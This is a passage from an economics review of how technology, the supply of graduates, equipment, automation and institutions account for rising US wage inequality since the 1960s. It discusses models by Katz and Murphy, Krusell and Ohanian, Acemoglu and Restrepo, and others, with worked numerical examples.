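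In *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?* (2001), David Card and Thomas Lemieux showed that the rise in the college premium between 1975 and 1995 was largely confined to younger workers. Their model gives each age group its own relative supply of graduates and treats workers of different ages as imperfect substitutes, so a 28-year-old graduate competes mainly with other young graduates. When a smaller share of a generation goes to college, its graduates become scarce, and the premium rises first among the young.

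Bowlus and colleagues interpret the same wages differently. College attendance was about 5 percentage points lower among people born in 1960 than among those born in 1950. If the marginal students were the ones who stayed away, the remaining graduates were more able on average. The college premium stopped rising sharply around 1990 for workers with 5 years of experience, around 2000 for those with 15, and around 2010 for those with 25, so the rise seems to have followed particular generations as they aged.

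That pattern is consistent with both accounts, because a generation with few graduates stays short of graduates as it ages. Katz and Murphy had considered changes in the quality of graduates and set them aside because the premium moved in much the same way within generations as it did overall. Their data stopped in 1987, before most of the wave had passed.

### Measuring skill instead of diplomas

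The standard method assumes that the skill each worker supplies is fixed over time within a group, so a 32-year-old man with a degree supplied as much skill in 2000 as one did in the 1960s. Any improvement in graduates' skill therefore appears as a higher price for skill and becomes part of the regression's estimate of technological change.

To separate the two, Bowlus and colleagues look at workers near the end of their careers, who have mostly stopped learning new skills. Suppose college graduates aged 52 earn $40 an hour, and a year later the same people earn $41 after inflation. Their skills have not changed, so the price of college skill has risen by 2.5 percent. If the pay of all college graduates, adjusted for age and sex, rose by 4 percent that year, the other 1.5 percentage points reflect more skill per graduate. Bowlus and colleagues use ages 50 to 59 for college graduates and 46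 to 55 for high-school graduates. They then divide the wage bill by the estimated price to get total supply.

The elasticities change a lot:

| Years and shape of the trend | σ, standard measures | σ, skill remeasured |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1987, straight | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 1988–2008, straight | −3.5 | 3.8 |
| 1963–2008, straight | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 1963–2008, break in 1992 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1963–2008, curved | 1.8 | 3.8 |
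| 1963–2017, curved | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The estimates no longer have the wrong sign, which is an improvement. But in the first two rows of the right-hand column, the effect of supply is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero, and the other estimates still range from 2.3 to 7.9 depending on the years and trend used.

Bowlus and colleagues also estimate versions without the smooth trend. In one, the level and growth rate of demand for skill can change at each recession, on the theory that firms reorganize when business is slack. This gives a σ of 5.2, and demand no longer slows in the early 1990s. Instead, it slows after the 2001 recession and recovers after 2008. But the equation uses 16 variables for 55 annual observations, and within two standard errors of the estimate, σ could be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 30. Another version replaces the recession terms with business spending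 on computers and software as a share of GDP, which is at least a direct measure of technology. It gives similar values of σ, mostly between 5 and 6.

With σ at 5.2, the 23-log-point rise in the premium between 1980 and 2000 splits into three parts. Technology added about 20 log points, the growing supply of graduates subtracted 12, and the rising quality of graduates relative to other workers added about 15, or roughly two thirds of the total rise.

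A higher σ also weakens the productivity argument against standard SBTC. Relative pay rises by only 29 percent of any gain in skilled workers' relative productivity when σ is 1.41, but by 81 percent when σ is 5.2. At the higher value, a 20-point effect on the premium requires a productivity gain of about 25 log points over two decades. Because skilled workers receive 30 percent of GDP, this adds only 7 or 8 log points to TFP, and US TFP growth was easily large enough to include that. The objection that standard SBTC cannot explain falling real wages still stands, though part of the fall could reflect lower skill, since the same method finds that recent generations of high-school graduates bring less skill to the market than earlier ones.

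The method is weakest at separating better graduates from better technology. If someone leaves college in 1990 able to program, and employers now pay well for programming, the change will not show up in wages near retirement for decades. The method therefore attributes the higher pay to the graduate's quality, although most people would say that the computer made this graduate's education worth more. The split between quality and technology is thus less certain than the split between supply and everything else.

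### Equipment in place of the trend

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, criticized earlier studies for attributing the rising premium to an unobserved factor. They proposed an observed one, the growth in equipment, which affects the premium through capital-skill complementarity. The price of equipment had been falling for decades relative to other goods, and firms had bought much more of it.

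Their production function has four inputs, which are equipment K, structures such as buildings S, skilled labor H and unskilled labor L:

Y = A × S^α × [μ·L^a + (1−μ)·(λ·K^b + (1−λ)·H^b)^(a/b)]^((1−α)/a)

The inner bracket combines equipment with skilled labor, and the outer one combines the result with unskilled labor. μ, λ and α set the weights of the inputs. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labor is 1/(1−b), and between equipment and unskilled labor it is 1/(1−a). Capital-skill complementarity means that a is greater than b, so equipment substitutes more easily for unskilled workers than for skilled ones. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) reports the original estimates as 0.67 for skilled labor and 1.67 for unskilled labor. By construction, 1.67 is also the elasticity between unskilled and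 skilled labor, which is within the range that Katz and Murphy's regression allows.

If the efficiency of each kind of worker stays constant, the college premium changes by

(a − b) × θ × (growth of K − growth of H) − (1 − a) × (growth of H − growth of L)

where θ is equipment's share of the income that equipment and skilled workers earn together. The second term is the effect of supply, as in Katz and Murphy. The first replaces their time trend. It raises the premium whenever equipment grows faster than the hours of skilled workers.

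With the original estimates, a − b is about 0.9 and 1 − a is about 0.6. A reasonable value for θ is 0.4. If skilled hours grow 3 percent a year faster than unskilled hours, this lowers the premium by 1.8 percent a year, and equipment has to grow 5 percent a year faster than skilled hours to keep the premium level. If equipment grows faster than that, the premium rises.

Researchers use the price of equipment to measure K. A computer bought for $1,000 in 1990 did far more than one bought for $1,000 in 1980, so they divide spending by a price index that adjusts for quality. In the index that Ohanian and colleagues use, the price of equipment relative to other goods fell 4.3 percent a year between 1963 and 1992, and 6.6 percent a year after that. By 2019 the stock of equipment was more than 80 times as large as in 1963, while the stock of structures was less than 5 times as large. An error in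 the quality adjustment would directly cause an error in the main explanatory variable.

Krusell and colleagues estimate the elasticities by matching the labor share, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wage bills, and the condition that investors expect the same return on equipment as on structures. They set the trends in worker efficiency to zero, so an unexplained drift in favor of skilled workers cannot improve the fit. Under these conditions, *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality* finds that changes in observed inputs account for most of the movement in the premium over 30 years, including its fall in the 1970s and recovery in the 1980s.

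This is a better explanation than a time trend because it identifies a cause that other researchers can measure and dispute. But the statistical test is weaker than it looks, because the equipment stock rose strongly throughout the period and, with 30 annual observations, behaves much like a trend. Almost any other quantity that rose over those decades might fit the data as well. Although the estimation does not target the premium directly, the ratio of the two wage bills equals the premium multiplied by the ratio of hours, so a close fit to the wage-bill ratio more or less guarantees a close fit to the premium.

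### The model after 1992

Ohanian and colleagues gave the model the harder test of forecasting. They kept the parameters from the 1963–1992 data and fed in the inputs recorded since. The model predicted the premium's continued rise until the early 2000s and the slowdown that followed, and missed only a pickup in the last few years before 2019. Its forecasts were far better than those of the Katz and Murphy equation, which went wrong soon after its sample ended.

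When Ohanian and colleagues re-estimated the model on data through 2019, the elasticities changed only slightly, to 0.76 for skilled labor and 1.76 for unskilled labor. In the version published in 2023, they again find very little change, and much stronger complementarity when they count only information and communications equipment. They report that Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality*, re-estimated the model through 2017 and also found that it explains the premium well. But they object that the implied returns on capital, 35 to 40 percent a year, are much too high.

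With the original parameters, the model forecast that the labor share would rise from an average of about 69 percent to 78 percent by 2019, but it fell. When equipment and skilled labor are hard to substitute, a large increase in cheap equipment makes skilled labor relatively scarce and raises its share of income. The re-estimated model reduces the forecast error by making the two somewhat easier to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.76. The new elasticity therefore partly reflects the need to fit the labor share, and does not necessarily mean that equipment became less useful to skilled workers.

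The failure looks less serious when income is measured after depreciation. Equipment now wears out or becomes obsolete faster, and replacing it takes a larger share of gross income. After subtracting depreciation, Ohanian and colleagues find no clear downward trend in the labor share, and the model matches its average almost exactly. This helps the case for complementarity. It also weakens one piece of evidence for automation, which should move income from workers to capital however quickly the machines wear out.

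### Helping the skilled or replacing the unskilled

Growth in equipment can raise the premium in this model for two reasons. Equipment may be a strong complement to skilled workers, which makes b low, or a close substitute for unskilled workers, which makes a high. The formula does not separate the two, because it multiplies the growth of equipment by the gap between a and b. The response of the premium to supply, 1 − a, could in principle separate them, but the original estimate of a is 0.401 with a standard error of 0.234. Two standard errors either way allow an elasticity between equipment and unskilled labor from 0.9 to more than 7. Ohanian and colleagues get a standard error of only 0.015 when they repeat the exercise on the original data, so the precision of the estimate is also in some doubt.

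Even a high value of a does not describe automation in the task model's sense. At the original estimates, 10 percent more equipment raises the unskilled wage by about 1 percent if everyone's hours stay the same, because the gain from higher output outweighs the competition from machines. The model can therefore reproduce the college premium almost perfectly without reproducing the fall in real wages among men without a high-school degree.

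*The nexus between labor share and income inequality* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) combines capital-skill complementarity with technical progress biased toward capital to account for both the labor share and income inequality in the United States. Adding this second force addresses the best-known failure of the complementarity model, which suggests that complementarity alone was not enough.

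Data on separate industries could help more, since industries bought equipment at different speeds. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimates the same production function for 53 US industries from 1988 to 2018 and finds complementarity in 44 of them. It is almost absent in food manufacturing and strong in legal services. The count is a rough check that the national result does not come from a handful of industries.

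The estimates of how much complementarity contributed are much less convincing. Valdes-Bobes could decompose the growth of the premium for only 28 of the 53 industries, and in the median industry complementarity accounts for 1,261 percent of that growth and supply for −685 percent. Shares this large usually arise when the change to be explained is close to zero, so that small errors in either part become large percentages. In legal services the estimated a is 1.0, the limit the model permits, at which unskilled workers and the combination of equipment and skilled labor are perfect substitutes. An estimate at this limit is more likely to result from having only 30 years of data for one industry than from perfect substitution in law firms.

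## Evidence from models of the whole economy

When Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 500 groups of workers, task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure. Their regressions show which groups fell behind others, but not whether automation made the average worker richer or poorer, because any gain that all groups share is included in the regression's constant. To find out, economists build a model of the whole economy, choose its parameters, and calculate what would have happened if only the technology had changed. They can estimate more effects this way than with a regression, but they have to make more assumptions.

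### What a comparison of groups leaves out

A comparison of groups also doesn't account well for shifts between industries. If robots make cars cheaper and people don't buy many more of them, households spend a smaller share of their income on cars and more on restaurants and health care. Demand then shifts toward workers in those services. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regressions control for the growth and decline of industries, but this also removes the part that automation caused.

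The regression's largest omission is ripple effects. Machinists who lose work to machines may become delivery drivers, which lowers drivers' pay even though no machine has taken over any driving. In the regression, drivers then appear as a group with little displacement and poor wage growth. The estimates therefore understate how much displacement would have hurt machinists if they had not changed occupations, and they attribute none of the drivers' loss to automation.

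### Two groups that compete for tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe ripple effects with a propagation matrix, a table that gives the effect of each group's displacement on the wage of every other group. A case with two equally large groups, machinists and drivers, shows how it works. Let λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, be 0.5, so that a group that loses 1 percent of its tasks takes a wage cut of 2 percent if it has nowhere else to go. Software now takes over 6 percent of the machinists' tasks and none of the drivers'. Without competition between the groups, machinists' wages fall by 12 percent and drivers' wages don't change. (The example leaves out the gain from higher output.)

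Now suppose that whenever machinists become 1 percent cheaper relative to drivers, employers give them 0.5 percent more tasks, which the drivers lose. Wages settle when machinists are down 8 percent and drivers 4 percent. At that point machinists are 4 percent cheaper than before relative to drivers, which wins them 2 percent more tasks and gives them back 4 of the 12 points. The drivers lose the same 4 points. The propagation matrix for this economy is:

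| | Displacement of machinists | Displacement of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on machinists' wage | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Effect on drivers' wage | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each entry is the fraction of one group's direct wage loss that reaches the group in that row. In general, the matrix is

Θ = (1 − (1/λ) × J)^(−1)

where J records how each group's task share responds to each group's wage. Multiplying Θ by the list of direct effects gives the final wage changes. The rows in the example add up to one because machinists can win tasks only from drivers. If cheaper workers can also win tasks back from machines, the rows add up to less than one, and part of the loss disappears.

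With 500 groups, the matrix has 250,000 entries, far more than 500 wage changes can determine. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore assume that two groups compete more closely if they worked in similar occupations and industries in 1980, or if they are alike in age and education. They then estimate how much a group's wage fell when similar groups lost tasks. In the version with the most control variables, when a group loses 1 percent of its tasks, its wage falls by 0.9 percent, rather than the 2 percent it would fall without competition. If all the other groups also lost 1 percent of their tasks, its wage would fall by about another 1.1 percent.

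### What automation does in the simulation

Acemoglu and Restrepo enter each group's task displacement between 1980 and 2016 into the model, inferring it from falling labor shares in industries that automated. They first calculate the gain from higher output. Total factor productivity rises by only 3.4 percent, but GDP per person rises by 21 percent because firms buy much more machinery. This growth alone would raise every group's wage by more than 40 percent. Shifts between industries explain only about 6 percent of the changes in the wage structure.

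Direct displacement then makes the groups' wages diverge, leaving some groups' real wages as much as 25 percent below their 1980 level. At this stage the model accounts for 93 percent of the observed changes in the wage structure. That share falls to 47 percent once the model includes ripple effects, which spread the losses as displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs. White male high-school graduates aged 26 to 35 lose 13.3 percent before ripple effects are included and 5.5 percent afterward. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high-school degree go from a gain of 2.6 percent to a loss of 3.3 percent.

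The table compares the final result with what happened between 1980 and 2016.

| | Observed change | Change due to automation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| College premium | +25.5% | +21.0% |
| Postgraduate premium | +40.4% | +22.4% |
| Women's pay relative to men's | +15.4% | +1.9% |
| Real wage, men without a high-school degree | −8.2% | −8.4% |
| Real wage, women without a high-school degree | +10.9% | −3.4% |
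| Average real wage | +29.2% | +5.2% |
| TFP | +35% | +3.4% |
| Labor share | −8 points | −10.4 points |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8 percent, according to their introduction, or 8.4 percent, according to their detailed results. Both figures are about as large as the whole decline in the census data they use, but smaller than the 15 percent decline in Autor's series. In their model, automation lowers real wages for groups that made up 42 percent of the 1980 population, compared with 53 percent for the groups whose real wages actually fell. Standard SBTC cannot produce real losses like these.

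Automation adds only about 3 percent to TFP, because it takes over tasks worth about 10 percent of GDP and saves 30 percent of their cost. US TFP rose by 35 percent, so the rest of the increase must have come from other kinds of progress. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that this other progress had little effect on inequality, except perhaps at the top.

Automation as measured here, however, explains almost none of the rise in postgraduates' wages relative to those of workers with only a college degree. Postgraduates gained about 15 points on this group in the data, but only 1 to 2 in the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that new technology may have complemented postgraduates' work, which is the skill-biased explanation, or that some professions came to pay their most successful members far more than the rest. The model also fails to explain most of women's wage gains relative to men, including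 those of women with little schooling.

Automation's 21-point contribution to the college premium is about 80 percent of the net rise, but a smaller share of the total upward pressure, because the growing supply of graduates held the premium down.

### Changing the assumptions

Acemoglu and Restrepo take several parameters from other research. They set λ at 0.5, following Anders Humlum's work on robot adoption, and the elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries at 0.2. They set the elasticity between capital and labor within an industry at 1, and use it to separate the effect of automation on the industry's labor share from the effect of changing wages and capital prices. They apply the 30 percent cost saving from industrial robots to all automation, including office software, because they have no data on how savings differ between technologies.

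| Assumption changed | Share of wage-structure changes explained | Rise in college premium | Real wage, men without a high-school degree | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 21.0% | −8.4% | +3.4% |
| λ = 0.3 | 44% | 20.2% | −7.7% | +3.4% |
| λ = 0.7 | 50% | 22.0% | −9.2% | +3.4% |
| Cost saving of 50% | 45% | 20.6% | −4.8% | +5.7% |
| Capital–labor elasticity of 0.8 | 39% | 19.7% | −5.6% | +3.9% |
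| Capital–labor elasticity of 1.2 | 54% | 21.6% | −11.1% | +3.0% |

The results for relative pay hardly change with λ, mainly because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the propagation matrix from the same wage changes that the model is then used to explain. With λ at 0.3, direct displacement alone would produce 143 percent of the changes in the wage structure, but stronger estimated ripple effects reduce this to 44 percent. The model's predictions cannot move far from the wage data whatever λ is, so their match with relative wages is not an independent test. The match also reflects the effect of automation only if displacement is unrelated to other forces that changed a group's pay.

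The results for real wages have less support from data because they depend on the theory and the assumed cost saving. If automation cut costs by 50 percent instead of 30, the estimated real-wage loss for the least educated men would shrink by almost half. The evidence that automation widened the wage gap between groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered the real wages of particular groups.

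The model also leaves out new tasks. Its formulas are exact only for small changes, so they are approximate for the groups that lost a quarter of their tasks.

### Automation of jobs that pay above the market

In the model so far, workers in the same group earn the same wage in every job. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) drops this assumption and lets some jobs pay rents, meaning pay above the group's base wage. A job may pay rents because well-paid workers try harder, or because a union or a licensing board keeps pay up. The wage for a task is the group's base wage multiplied by a markup of one or more that differs between tasks.

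A firm that decides whether to automate looks at the wage it pays, including the rent. If a welder earns $27 an hour but could earn $20 elsewhere, and a robot does an hour's welding for $24, the firm buys the robot and saves $3 an hour. But the $24 spent on the robot frees an hour of work that is worth only $20 in another job, so total output net of the machine's cost falls by $4. The welder loses $7 an hour even if the market wage for people with the same skills doesn't change. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss rent dissipation. Automation causes a lot of it because, other things equal, firms have the strongest reason to automate the jobs with the highest rents.

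No survey records rents, so they have to be inferred from other data. One method uses the spread of pay within each demographic group. If automation only reduced demand for a group, everyone's wages in that group would fall by about the same percentage. If it also removed the group's best-paying jobs, workers in the upper part of the group would lose more, and those at the bottom would have no rent to lose. In US data for 1980 to 2016, the losses associated with automation are largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of a group's wages and smaller on either side.

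The other method is to score jobs by the rent they probably pay and see whether exposed groups moved out of the high-scoring ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo use three scores: how much an industry or occupation pays comparable workers, how much pay people lose after a layoff, and how rarely workers quit, since people seldom quit a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. The US workforce as a whole moved toward jobs with lower rents, and the groups exposed to automation moved furthest. Both methods imply that the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

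In the November 2025 version of their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in between-group inequality since 1980 to automation. Lower demand for the exposed groups' labor accounts for 42 percentage points, and lost rents account for the other 10, about a fifth of automation's contribution. They compare the contribution of lost rents with the findings of a 1992 study by John Bound and George Johnson, which attributed 10 to 20 percent of the wage changes between groups from 1979 to 1988 to lost rents from all causes.

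The effect on productivity is much larger. Cost savings from automation added 3 percent to total factor productivity between 1980 and 2016, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent. If these estimates are right, a great deal of automation redistributed income but barely increased output.

This result depends on the high pay being rent. A worker who earns more than others with the same age and education may have skills that the census doesn't record. Danieli's skill-replacing technology would also hurt the better-paid workers in an exposed group most. In that case, the uneven losses inside groups would reflect a fall in the value of skill, and the firm's decision to automate would not be wasteful. Quit rates help distinguish rent from unrecorded skill, since a worker paid only for general skill could earn as much elsewhere and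 has little reason to stay. But skills useful in only one firm could also keep people from quitting.

Unions also lost members in many of the industries that bought robots, and weaker unions would lower workers' rents even without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that their results hold up when they control for other influences, such as minimum wages and pay that compensates for unpleasant work. But their model treats the markups as fixed, so a union in it cannot accept lower pay to keep a plant from automating. If unions and firms did bargain efficiently in this way, automation would waste much less.

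### Computers as tools for workers

*Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (Burstein, Morales and Vogel, 2019) gives a different account of the same decades, in which computers raise the skill premium by helping the people who use them. It finds that computers alone account for about 60 percent of the rise in the premium between 1984 and 2003, and that computers and changing demand for occupations together account for about 80 percent.

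Burstein and colleagues' model has many groups of workers and many occupations, and each worker uses either a computer or other equipment. It includes three kinds of comparative advantage. Some groups get more out of a computer than others do in the same job. Some groups are better suited to certain occupations, whatever equipment they use. And computers are more useful in some occupations than in others, such as in accounting than in bricklaying. Burstein and colleagues rerun the model without some of these advantages to show that all three matter.

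The data show how many people in each group and occupation use a computer. Suppose that, in one occupation, 60 percent of graduates and 20 percent of other workers use one, and that better computers make each user 10 percent more productive. Average productivity then rises by 6 percent among the graduates and 2 percent among the others, which widens the gap between them by about 4 percentage points. Computers can also change pay by lowering the price of an occupation's work.

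Burstein and colleagues stress that they measure the spread of computers and the changes in demand for occupations without directly using wage changes. This is an advantage over a method that fits part of the model to the wage changes it is meant to explain. In an early draft, the two forces also explained roughly half of the rise in women's relative pay, which the automation model hardly explains. They attribute the wage changes that these forces and the changing supply of workers don't explain to other changes in each group's productivity. Binder (2014), who presented the draft, quotes its description of these other changes as a residual that makes the model match observed relative wages. The residual can include the effects of weaker unions as easily as those of better technology.

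### How the same computer can help or replace

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens inside a single piece of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo add machines and workers together:

output of a task = (productivity of machines × machines) + (productivity of workers × hours)

Burstein and colleagues multiply them, with α as the weight of equipment:

output = machines^α × (productivity × hours)^(1−α)

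If a model adds the contributions of labor and computers to a task, the task can be done without people. Once software can process an invoice for less than a clerk costs, the firm uses only software for that task. If the model multiplies the contributions instead, output is zero without labor, so every computer needs a person to use it. Cheaper computers then equip the clerk better, and the clerk processes more invoices. The clerk may still lose relative to other workers if the price of processing falls a lot, but not because the computer has taken over the work.

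Burstein and colleagues therefore could not have found computers directly replacing workers, whatever the data. Their measure of computers would also have missed it, because a record of who uses a computer at work includes the manager who reads the accounts on a screen but not the bookkeeper whose job no longer exists. If software eliminates most bookkeeping, the model counts the fall in demand for bookkeepers in the 20 points that come from changing demand for occupations. Those 20 points may include some of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation.

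The automation estimates have the opposite limitation. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure displacement by the fall in an industry's labor share associated with its spending on robots, specialized machinery and software. If a program makes an engineer twice as productive and the labor share stays the same, they count no automation, and the engineer's gain becomes part of the wage change they leave unexplained.

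Whether a computer seems to replace workers or complement them also depends on whether we look at tasks or whole occupations. A bookkeeper adds up columns, checks receipts and explains the figures to the owner, among other tasks. Software that does the adding replaces the bookkeeper in that task. But with λ at 0.5, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so cheaper adding increases the demand for checking and explaining. An economist who observes only the occupation sees a bookkeeper with a computer handling more accounts than before, and may reasonably call the computer a complement. Because the same purchase can fit both descriptions, the 60 percent due to computers in one model and the 80 percent due to automation in the other partly cover the same events, and we can't add them.

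Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, combine several of these possibilities in one model, in which technology can make people faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. They apply the model to the future effects of artificial intelligence, so their results are projections, not evidence about wages since 1980. In their middle scenario, the ratio of the 90th to the 10th wage percentile falls by 24 percent, almost entirely because simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for better jobs. Automation raises average wages but has little effect on relative wages. In their model, whether automation widens pay gaps depends on whose tasks the machines take over.

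### Adding firms and a minimum wage

None of these models includes a minimum wage, and they either leave out differences in pay between firms or treat them as fixed. *Supply, Demand, Institutions, and Firms* shows how much these simplifications can matter. Haanwinckel's model assigns workers to tasks and gives firms some power to set wages, because workers don't change employers over every small difference in pay. Some firms pay more than others for the same worker, and all firms must pay at least the minimum wage.

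In Haanwinckel's model, a change in technology or education affects pay by changing both the value of a skill inside each firm and which workers end up at high-wage firms. Haanwinckel estimates the model on data from Brazil, where wage inequality fell between 1998 and 2012 while schooling and the minimum wage rose. More education reduced the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers inside firms, but it also moved skilled workers toward high-wage firms, which limited its effect on overall inequality. The entry of more high-wage firms increased the effect of schooling on average log wages by 33 percent.

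Higher minimum wages and changes in demand for labor drove most of the fall in inequality. The higher minimum wages would have reduced it much more if the supply of and demand for skills had not changed. The estimated contribution of each force therefore depends on which others the economist holds fixed, so no single split between technology and institutions is correct for all purposes.

These numbers are not direct evidence about the United States, where inequality rose, but the same problem applies to the American simulations. Acemoglu and Restrepo let automation lower the wages of workers without a high-school degree to whatever level the market sets. Under a binding minimum wage, some of these workers would lose their jobs or move to other employers instead, and the measured fall in pay would be smaller. Automation's share could be larger or smaller than 50 percent in a simulation that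 also included firms and the changing US minimum wage.

### How far displaced workers can move

The ripple effects in these simulations depend on how easily displaced workers find other kinds of work. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) estimates how easily workers can move between occupations. Fan argues that automation affects similar jobs at the same time. For example, an assembly worker could become a welder fairly easily, but machines have taken over welding as well. The jobs that are still safe require skills the assembly worker doesn't have.

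Fan rates 306 occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, and assumes that a person who is good at one job is probably also good at jobs that require similar skills. To measure exposure to automation, Fan uses ChatGPT to classify 19,200 work tasks by whether machines could do them. Fan then estimates the strength of the links between occupations from how employment and wages responded to automation between 1980 and 2010.

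In a standard model, where every occupation is equally easy to reach from every other, a 1 percent rise in one occupation's relative wage increases its relative employment by about 3 percent (an elasticity of 3.12). When Fan lets similar occupations be closer substitutes, the elasticity drops to 1.10 between jobs that use different skills. Between jobs that rely on the same skill, it is 4.8 for cognitive work and 2.1 for manual work. Manual workers, whom automation hurt most, therefore also have the most difficulty using their skills in another job.

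In Fan's model, workers who lose wages to automation recover about 20 percent of the loss by changing occupation, compared with 30 percent in the standard model. When demand for an occupation falls, part of the fall turns into lower wages and the rest into lower employment. The share that turns into lower wages is 30 percent for every occupation in the standard model, but in Fan's model it ranges from 20 to 50 percent and is 40 to 45 percent for production workers.

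The 20 percent is a long-run estimate, after workers have had time to move. It compares two states of the economy and doesn't follow workers from one to the other. In an earlier version, Fan also traced the transition year by year. As automation spread gradually in that version, employment shifts absorbed about two thirds of the change in demand, and mobility offset about half of the wage losses. Even so, a gap of up to 50 percent opened between the wages of the most and least exposed occupations. Because workers move very slowly at first, with a short-run elasticity of only 0.07, the same amount of automation harms them more if it arrives quickly.

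Fan's measure of exposure to automation is the weakest part of the analysis. ChatGPT's ratings reflect what machines can do today, while the wage data reflect what firms adopted between 1980 and 2010. If a task is rated as easy to automate but few firms automated it before 2010, the estimates of how workers responded will also be inaccurate.

Fan's 20 percent is compatible with the simulation by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which ripple effects cut the changes in the wage structure in half, because the two figures measure different things. Ripple effects narrow the gap between groups partly by lowering other workers' pay, as happened to the drivers in the earlier example when machinists competed with them. Displaced workers can therefore recover only a little of their lost pay while the gap between them and their new competitors shrinks by much more. In that example, the machinists regain a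 third of what they lost, and the gap shrinks by two thirds.

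## Evidence from decomposing the whole wage distribution

Most of the evidence so far compares averages, such as the pay of graduates with that of other workers. To include inequality within these groups, economists decompose the whole wage distribution. They estimate how it would have changed if only one factor had changed, such as the education of the workforce or the pay for each level of education. These decompositions provided some of the main early evidence for skill-biased technological change, because they traced much of the rise in inequality in the 1980s to a higher return to education. For later decades, several of them attribute much less of the change to technology, especially in the lower half of the distribution. Economists disagree about whether technology really had a smaller effect in those decades or the method understates it.

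### Three hypothetical distributions

Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce developed an influential early method in *Wage Inequality and the Rise in Returns to Skill* (1993). They split each worker's log wage into the part that education and experience predict and the remainder, called the residual. They describe the residual by the worker's rank among people with the same education and experience, and by how much pay differs between ranks. They then estimate what wages would have been if only the education and experience of the workforce had changed, then let the pay for education and experience change as well, and finally let the residuals spread out.

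Between 1963 and 1989, real weekly pay for American men fell by about 5 percent at the 10th percentile and rose by about 40 percent at the 90th. Much of the widening was in the residuals, the part of pay that workers' recorded characteristics don't explain. Juhn, Murphy and Pierce interpreted it as higher pay for skills that surveys don't record, and therefore as a sign that demand for skill in general had risen. But residuals also contain luck, worker rents and errors in survey answers, and the decomposition cannot separate these from skill.

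In 1996, John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux used weights instead of a wage equation to estimate what the later wage distribution would look like if the mix of workers' characteristics had not changed. Suppose graduates are 25 percent of workers in the earlier year and 50 percent in the later one. Counting each later graduate as half a person, and each later non-graduate as one and a half, gives a sample with the later year's wages and the earlier year's share of graduates. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the wage distribution, and it works for any measure of inequality.

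Reweighting makes it awkward to divide an effect among many characteristics, such as education, occupation and union membership. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, offered a regression that does this for any percentile. In place of each worker's wage *w*, they use

*q* + (*τ* − *D*) / *f*(*q*)

where *q* is the wage at percentile *τ*, *D* is 1 if the worker earns *q* or less and 0 otherwise, and *f*(*q*) measures how closely workers cluster around that wage. The average of this quantity over all workers is *q* itself, so a regression on workers' characteristics shows how each one moves the percentile. For example, suppose the median wage is $20 and about 4 percent of workers earn within each dollar around it. If a change in the workforce moves 1 percent of workers from below $20 to above it, the median rises by 0.01/0.04, or 25 cents. The result is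 accurate for small changes and approximate for large ones. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, combine the two methods. They reweight to separate the effect of the mix of workers from the effect of pay, then use the regressions to divide each effect among the characteristics.

### An example with two groups

Consider an economy where the share of graduates doubles while their pay rises and becomes more varied.

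| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' share of workers | 25% | 50% |
| Gap in average log pay between graduates and others | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Variance of log pay among non-graduates | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance of log pay among graduates | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total variance of log pay | 0.255 | 0.365 |

The total variance rises by 0.110. If each group kept its earlier pay while the workforce took on its later mix, the variance would be 0.290, which is 0.035 above its earlier level. This composition effect is about a third of the rise. The remaining 0.075 is the effect of changes in pay.

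The result depends on which year's pay we use. With the later pay and the earlier mix of workers, the variance is 0.305, so composition accounts for 0.060, more than half of the rise. Composition matters more in this calculation because extra graduates add more to inequality when their pay is higher and more varied. Both calculations also assume that the number of graduates does not affect pay, whereas in Katz and Murphy's regression a larger supply of graduates lowers their wage premium.

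### When technology changes who does a job

The parts of a decomposition always add up to the total change, but the pay effect measures a change in pay only if the skills that the survey doesn't record have the same distribution in both years among workers with the same recorded characteristics. Economists call this assumption ignorability. It allows graduates to be more able than other workers, for instance, as long as the difference is the same in both years.

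Technology can easily break this assumption by changing who does a job. Suppose half of all clerks earn $24 an hour because they are especially good at the work, and the other half earn $16, for an average of $20. New software then leads half of the better-paid clerks to become managers. The average clerk now earns $18.67, about 7 percent less, although none of the remaining clerks took a pay cut. An economist who knows only each worker's occupation and wage would conclude that clerical work pays less. If every clerk's pay had also risen by 7 percent, the economist would have found almost no change in average pay.

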